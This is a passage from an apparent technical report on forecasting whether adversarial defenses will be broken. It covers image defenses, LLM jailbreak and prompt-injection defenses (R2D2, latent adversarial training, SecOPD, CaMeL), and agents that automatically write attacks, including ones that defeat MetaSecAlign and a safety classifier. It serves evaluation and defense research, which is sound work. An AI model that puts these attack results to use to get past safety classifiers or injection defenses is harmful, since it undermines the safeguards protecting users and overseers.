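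R2D2's protection against GCG, the attack it trained on, is the closest parallel to PGD training. In the *MixAT* evaluation, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but paraphrases succeeded 65% of the time. As with l-infinity training on images, the defense held within a narrow threat model and failed outside it. Unlike in the image setting, a language model's attackers have no reason to stay within that threat model. R2D2 also refuses harmless requests, which makes its success against GCG less impressive.

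Latent adversarial training did better on usefulness. The version that Sheshadri and colleagues released for Llama 3 8B answered every harmless request in the *MixAT* test. GCG never succeeded against it, and at least one of the seven attacks worked on 40% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the original model, so the defense clearly helped. But it looked much weaker than in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests. PAIR, an automated conversational attack, succeeded 20% of the time, against the 3.3% they had measured with different requests and a different grader.

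SecOPD, another defense that trains the agent, has the best independent result against prompt injection. He et al., who were promoting a competing method, found that SecOPD reduced the success rate of their stronger attack program from 70% to 30% and of their weaker one from 40% to 15%. The defended model completed 84.54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93.81% for the undefended model.

CaMeL defends an agent without training the model. One model plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted data. Instructions hidden in that data therefore can't directly add actions to the fixed plan. He et al. measured average attack success rates of 1.71% on Qwen3-4B and 1.33% on Llama 3.1 8B, but they tested only attacks written in advance. The separation also makes it harder for the agent to change its plan when the data warrants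 it. Under attack, the Qwen3-4B agent completed 37.05% of users' tasks with CaMeL, compared with 44.48% without a defense.

### What the image case had that these lack

PGD training on images uses a fixed set of allowed changes and, at every weight update, runs a new low-compute search for a change close to the worst in that set. Evaluators then test the network on the same set. Language models have no such set. CAT also repeats a low-compute search throughout training, but it searches over changes to embeddings, which someone typing a prompt can't make. Methods that search for real text train against attacks a user could type, but these searches take too much compute to run enough of them.

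Most defended language models are still ordinary differentiable networks, and being one is among the five features that might explain why PGD training survived. This feature helps evaluators less with language models, because following the gradient doesn't reliably lead to a better prompt. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the search for prompts was poor, and there is no equivalent of AutoAttack to determine whether it was.

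The Go results suggest that the most important missing condition is a much more efficient way to find varied, strong attacks. Go has exact rules and scoring, yet its defended programs still lost. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because a Go attack unfolds over a whole game and KataGo learned mainly by playing itself. But it gives little reason to expect that a precise threat model alone would give language models the record that PGD training has on images.

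## How should the probability of a break be set for each type of defense?

The best starting point is how often attackers have broken defenses of the same type, corrected for how few defenses they examined and how they chose them. On the evidence so far, a reasonable probability of a break is close to 90% for a defense that relies on preprocessing, randomness or detection, and about 15% for plain PGD training. A defense that adds a component to adversarial training needs two forecasts, one for the underlying network and one for the claimed improvement, because the network usually stays robust while the improvement disappears.

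### What the re-evaluation studies counted

| Type of defense | Study | How they chose defenses | What counts as a break | Examined | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | Every ICLR 2018 paper in scope | Accuracy below the claim | 2 | 0 |
| Preprocessing, randomness, detection | Athalye and colleagues | The same | The same | 7 | 7 (one partly) |
| Detectors | Carlini and Wagner | First seven papers on the subject | Evaded, or never worked | 10 | 10 (one "not completely") |
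| Detectors | Bryniarski and colleagues | Not broken before | Evaded, with the classifier at 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed | Tramèr and colleagues | One per idea | Accuracy far below the claim | 13 | 13 |
| Networks without randomness | Croce and Hein | Recent papers from leading conferences | More than 10 points lost | 49 | 13 |
| Test-time step on an adversarially trained network | Croce and colleagues | A representative variety | More than 10 points lost | 5 | 1 |
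| Test-time step on a network with little or no robustness | Croce and colleagues | The same | The same | 4 | 4 |
| Language model defenses | Nasr and colleagues | To cover different techniques | Attacks succeed over 70% of the time | 12 | 12 |

This report uses a ten-point threshold for convenience in comparing the studies, since neither Croce and Hein nor Croce and colleagues set one. Adding up the last column would make little sense because the studies use different definitions and some deliberately looked for variety.

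The ICLR 2018 survey is the least selective of these studies. The conference's reviewers had already chosen the papers, so the attackers couldn't add a defense that looked weak or skip one that looked difficult. Their rule excluded only three defenses: two with proofs, and ensemble adversarial training, which made no white-box claim. The sample is still small and comes from one conference in one year, and reviewers may have favored papers with impressive claims.

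Carlini and Wagner also tested a nearly complete set of defenses, but only of early detectors. Tramèr and colleagues favored variety, so their sample overrepresents unusual designs, but they reported on every defense they initially selected and therefore didn't leave out any that survived. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other didn't reply.

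None of these studies gives a break rate for defenses with proofs. Such a defense can fail only if the proof or the software is wrong, which should be rare but does happen. Talluri describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### From counts to probabilities

A simple way to turn a count into a probability is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every break rate $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is the Beta(1,1) distribution. If attackers break $k$ of $n$ defenses, the updated distribution is

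$$p\mid k,n\ \sim\ \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k),\qquad \text{with mean}\ \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The mean is the probability that the next defense of that type will break. Using it has the same effect as adding one imaginary break and one imaginary survival to the counts, which keeps a short run of results from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

For the ICLR 2018 defenses, this gives:

| Group | Broken | Distribution | Mean | 95% bound |
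|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0 of 2 | Beta(1,3) | 1/4 (0.25) | Below 0.63 |
| The other seven | 7 of 7 | Beta(8,1) | 8/9 (0.89) | Above 0.69 |
| All nine together | 7 of 9 | Beta(8,3) | 8/11 (0.73) | Above 0.49 |
| *Counting the partial break as survival* | | | | |
| The other seven | 6 of 7 | Beta(7,2) | 7/9 (0.78) | Above 0.53 |
| All nine together | 6 of 9 | Beta(7,4) | 7/11 (0.64) | Above 0.39 |

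Solving $(1-p)^3=0.05$ gives the bound for adversarial training, $p=0.63$, so two survivals are compatible with a method that breaks more than half the time. The mean of 1/4 also depends heavily on the imaginary pair, and would be 1/6 with half an imaginary break and half an imaginary survival.

Defense-GAN was the one defense that was only partly broken, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. Counting it as a survival lowers its group's mean probability of a break by 11 percentage points. The change is this large because the group is small.

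The comparison between the two groups is much firmer than either figure. If $p_1$ is the break rate for adversarial training and $p_2$ is the rate for the others, then

$$P(p_1>p_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_2)^3\big]=\frac{6}{9\cdot10\cdot11}\approx0.006.$$

If the nine defenses are independent trials and the grouping is fair, there is a 99.4% chance that adversarial training has the lower break rate, but both assumptions are questionable.

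### Sharing evidence between types

Partial pooling estimates a break rate for each type of defense and pulls it toward a common rate, most strongly for types with few examples. It is a compromise between using one rate for all types, which hides their differences, and estimating each type separately. Separate estimates don't account for anything the types have in common, such as overoptimistic designers and weak evaluations.

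Suppose the common rate is 70%, close to the pooled mean, and it counts as much as $s$ imaginary defenses. The estimate for a type is then

$$\frac{k+0.7s}{n+s}.$$

| Weight of the common rate, $s$ | Adversarial training | The other seven | Fit, relative to complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Complete pooling | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

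The last column compares how probable the observed results are under each setting. They are about eleven times as probable under light pooling as under complete pooling, since seven breaks in one group and none in the other would be unlikely if the rates were equal. But two groups are too few to measure how much types of defense vary in general, and a cautious forecaster in 2018 could have justified a moderate setting such as $s=5$. That setting would have given adversarial training a 50% probability of a break and the others almost 90%. Partial pooling therefore changes the estimate far more for the method with two examples than for the group with seven.

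### How biased are the counts?

If attackers prefer to target defenses that look weak, the observed break rate will be too high. Breaking thirteen of thirteen defenses gives a mean break probability of 14/15, or odds of 14 to 1. If the attackers had been three times as likely to select a weak defense as a strong one, the corrected odds would be about 4.7 to 1, a probability of 82%. The preference for weak defenses would have to be extreme to make a break unlikely.

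**Variants of one method aren't independent trials.** In Croce and Hein's study, at least 13 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lost no more than six points each. Treating them as 13 separate survivals gives a break prior of 1/15, or 7%. But the networks share most of their training method, so an attack that broke one would probably break many others. A rough correction replaces $n$ with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

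where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes. With $\rho=0.2$, the 13 networks count as 3.8 and the break prior rises to 17%. With $\rho=0.5$, they count as 1.9 and it rises to 26%. However many more variants survive, at $\rho=0.5$ they can never count as more than two.

The same correction applies to the breaks, because Athalye and colleagues traced their seven to three causes. Counting three breaks instead of seven lowers the mean from 8/9 to 4/5.

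**Defining the types after seeing which defenses survived can make the pattern look stronger than it is.** If someone picked two of the nine ICLR defenses at random, the chance of picking exactly the two survivors would be 1 in 36. But there are many ways to group defenses, and with ten unrelated groupings to choose from, the chance that at least one would isolate the survivors is about 25%.

"Relies on obfuscated gradients" is an especially poor category for forecasting, because attackers discovered this reliance only by attacking the defenses. A useful type has to be recognizable from the paper that proposes the defense. Even then, the estimate depends on how broadly the type is defined. Three of the seven broken defenses, including thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, also proposed a version with adversarial training. If the type is "uses adversarial training", three of its five defenses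 were broken, and the mean probability of a break is 4/7 instead of 1/4.

The 13 surviving networks have the same problem. Six others in their part of the study lost more than 11 points, and some of those also trained on adversarial examples. If all six did, there would be six breaks in 19 and a mean of 1/3. The 15% for plain PGD training is therefore a judgment within a range of roughly 7% to 33%. It's in the lower half because the defenses of this kind that are known to have failed changed what the training attack searches for, and plain PGD training doesn't.

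**Defenses that nobody has seriously attacked don't count as survivors.** Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might propose defenses when they assembled *AutoAdvExBench*, and they cite breaks of just over thirty defenses. The ratio, about 2%, can't be used as a break rate because most of the 1,652 have never faced a determined attacker. Carlini and colleagues also note that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense publishable, so some breaks probably never appear in print.

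A simple update shows how little silence is worth. Let $q$ be the probability that the attention a defense has received would have broken it if it were weak. If no break has appeared, then

$$\text{new odds of a break}=\text{old odds}\times(1-q).$$

A preprocessing defense starts with odds of 8 to 1 that it can be broken, or a probability of 89%. If no break has been published, the odds fall by an amount that depends on $q$, the chance that someone would have found and published a break if one existed. If $q$ is 10%, the odds fall to 7.2 to 1 and the probability to 88%. If $q$ is 90%, as it might be after a long public contest with released weights, the probability falls to 44%.

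### Can AI agents supply the missing attacks?

An inexpensive automated attacker could test defenses that people have ignored. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Tramèr and three others later built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well language models could automate such attacks.

The search began with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple classifier cut these to about 10,000, and a language model cut those to 1,652. Requiring public code and checking by hand left 211 distinct defenses. Most of these still wouldn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The remaining 46 papers supplied 51 implementations, and 24 tidy versions of defenses from a self-study course brought the total to 75.

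Carlini and colleagues left out most near-identical variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would probably work on the rest. This improves the benchmark, but the share of its defenses that were broken is therefore not the break rate for all published defenses.

Agents broke the following shares of defenses, where breaking a defense means reducing its accuracy to below half of its clean accuracy. The last two rows are from the conference version of Carlini and colleagues' paper.

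| Attacker | Tidy versions (%) | Research code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

Many of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defenses were. In the first version of the study, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. An agent reproduced some randomized defenses correctly but failed to recognize the match because the outputs were never identical. Other agents got stuck on steps without a usable gradient. One agent invented a gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the best agent never found a fix.

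The agents also missed weaknesses that people had already found. These are accuracies in percent:

| Defense | Unattacked | Best agent in the first version | Best published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2 | 83.7 | 10.9 |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0 | 62.9 | Under 5 |
| Pre-training on other images | 88.7 | 60.6 | 54.9 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 57.2 | 53.1 |

The implementations and test images differ somewhat from those in the published attacks, but this can't explain such large gaps for the first two defenses. On the two adversarially trained networks, the agents did worse than AutoAttack. Surviving one of these agents was therefore weak evidence of robustness. If $q$ is 37%, a failed attack lowers the probability of a break for a preprocessing defense from 89% to only 83%.

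These results are for 2025 models, and the current rate is probably much higher. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the first version of the study, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave a defense untested.

Agents have since made progress on language model defenses. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* gave coding assistants the code of three prompt injection defenses, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants figured out how each defense worked and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

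*Claudini* (2026) had agents write new attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. The agents started with more than 30 published methods, then repeatedly wrote a new one, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the results to plan the next. They developed one set of algorithms on unrelated models, using the artificial task of making a model output random words. The best of these succeeded on all 50 test cases against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while the best earlier automated method succeeded on 82%. Against a safety classifier from OpenAI, agents reached 80%, compared with 48% for earlier methods.

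Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. These results are encouraging for testing new defenses that resemble old ones, but they are weaker evidence about defenses that take a new idea to break. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defense.

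Automated attacks can still be weak in a particular setting. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts prompt injections to each defense without access to the model's weights. It tested ten defenses on five models and found that testing with fixed attacks often overestimates security. But when *APEX* (2026), which proposes another agent defense, tried AutoDojo with one recent model, AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks. *APEX* therefore left that setting out of its adaptive tests, which was the right decision. A failed attack should lower the prior probability of a break only if the same attacker can break comparable defenses known to be weak.

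If agents come to break 90% of weak defenses for a few dollars each, a defense's survival will become informative about its robustness within days instead of years. Old defenses would no longer be presumed robust just because they have no known break, a presumption that was never really justified. The original PGD-trained networks are at less risk because they have already faced years of public attacks.

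### Forecasting points lost

For adversarial training, the probability of a break is a poor summary even when it's accurate. Almost every network loses some robust accuracy under stronger attacks, and whether the loss counts as a break depends on the threshold. A forecast of how many percentage points the network will lose is more useful and easier to score afterward.

AutoAttack reduced the claimed robust accuracy of six well-known CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD or a close relative by 2.48 to 4.72 points, with a median of 3.2. If a new network is comparable to these six, its loss is equally likely to fall in any of the seven intervals below, between and above theirs, so it has a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of losing more than 4.72 points. The probability of a break is lower than that, because a loss of five points would still be erosion.

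These networks are well known partly because they held up, so the forecast is somewhat optimistic. It also applies only to CIFAR-10, since losses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have been larger.

The attack used to test the claim matters even more. The papers that reported those six figures mostly used versions of PGD, whereas later attacks have barely lowered AutoAttack's figures for plain adversarially trained networks. A forecaster should therefore expect a claim based on ordinary PGD to lose about three points, and one based on AutoAttack to lose well under one point. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so the expected loss for AutoAttack claims isn't zero.

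### Two invented defenses

Suppose a new paper claims 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 under 20-step PGD for a wide network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, a new learning-rate schedule and 20 million generated images. The network has no added components at test time, and its weights are public.

This is a plain PGD variant, so the starting probability that it will lose more than ten points is about 15%. The central forecast is a loss of three points, to 67%. If someone then runs AutoAttack and gets 67%, the probability of a further loss of more than ten points should fall from 15% to 2%, assuming $q$ is 90%.

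Other evidence would raise the probability of a break. Gradient masking would be the likely explanation if random search beat the gradient attacks by several points, or if accuracy fell sharply between 20 and 200 attack steps. If the training attack took only one step, or moved internal features instead of raising the loss, the defense would no longer belong in the plain category, and a starting probability above 50% would be reasonable. Talluri reports that even TRADES, a familiar loss function, can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight $\beta$.

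Suppose a second paper puts a randomized purifier in front of the same network, which has 67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper claims 75% robust accuracy for the combination, based on adversarial examples made against the network alone and then passed through the purifier.

The starting point should be the four purifiers that Croce and colleagues tested on adversarially trained networks, not the 8/9 figure for preprocessing, because most of the defenses behind that figure protected networks with no robustness of their own. None of the four purifiers improved on the network alone, and neither did PixelDefend when Athalye and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Five failures in five give a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the new purifier adds nothing.

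Accuracy need not collapse, though. The four purifiers ended up between 0 and 5.5 points below the underlying network, with a median of 1.5, so the forecast for the new defense is about 65.5%, with a plausible range of 61.5% to 67%. That is roughly 9.5 points below its claim, which puts the chance of crossing a ten-point threshold close to 50%. The more informative prediction is that the eight-point improvement will disappear.

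The designers' own test should hardly change these figures, because its examples are made against the network alone, without the purifier. A stronger test would combine exact gradients with EOT over at least 50 random draws, as Talluri recommends for randomized defenses. Croce and colleagues sometimes also fixed the random seed to find out whether a defense's apparent strength came from its optimization or its randomness.

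The effect of a failed attack on the 86% depends on who ran it and how good it was:

| New evidence | Assumed $q$ | Probability that the purifier adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86% |
| An agent like those of 2025 fails to remove the gain | 37% | 79% |
| A skilled outside team fails, using exact gradients | 80% | 55% |
| A second, independent team also fails | 80% | 19% |

The last row requires the second team to use a different approach. If both teams use the same faulty gradient code, the second team's failure to break the defense adds almost no evidence that it works. Errors of this kind affected several evaluations of diffusion purifiers. Reported breaks also need checking. For example, the first evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere had a bug.
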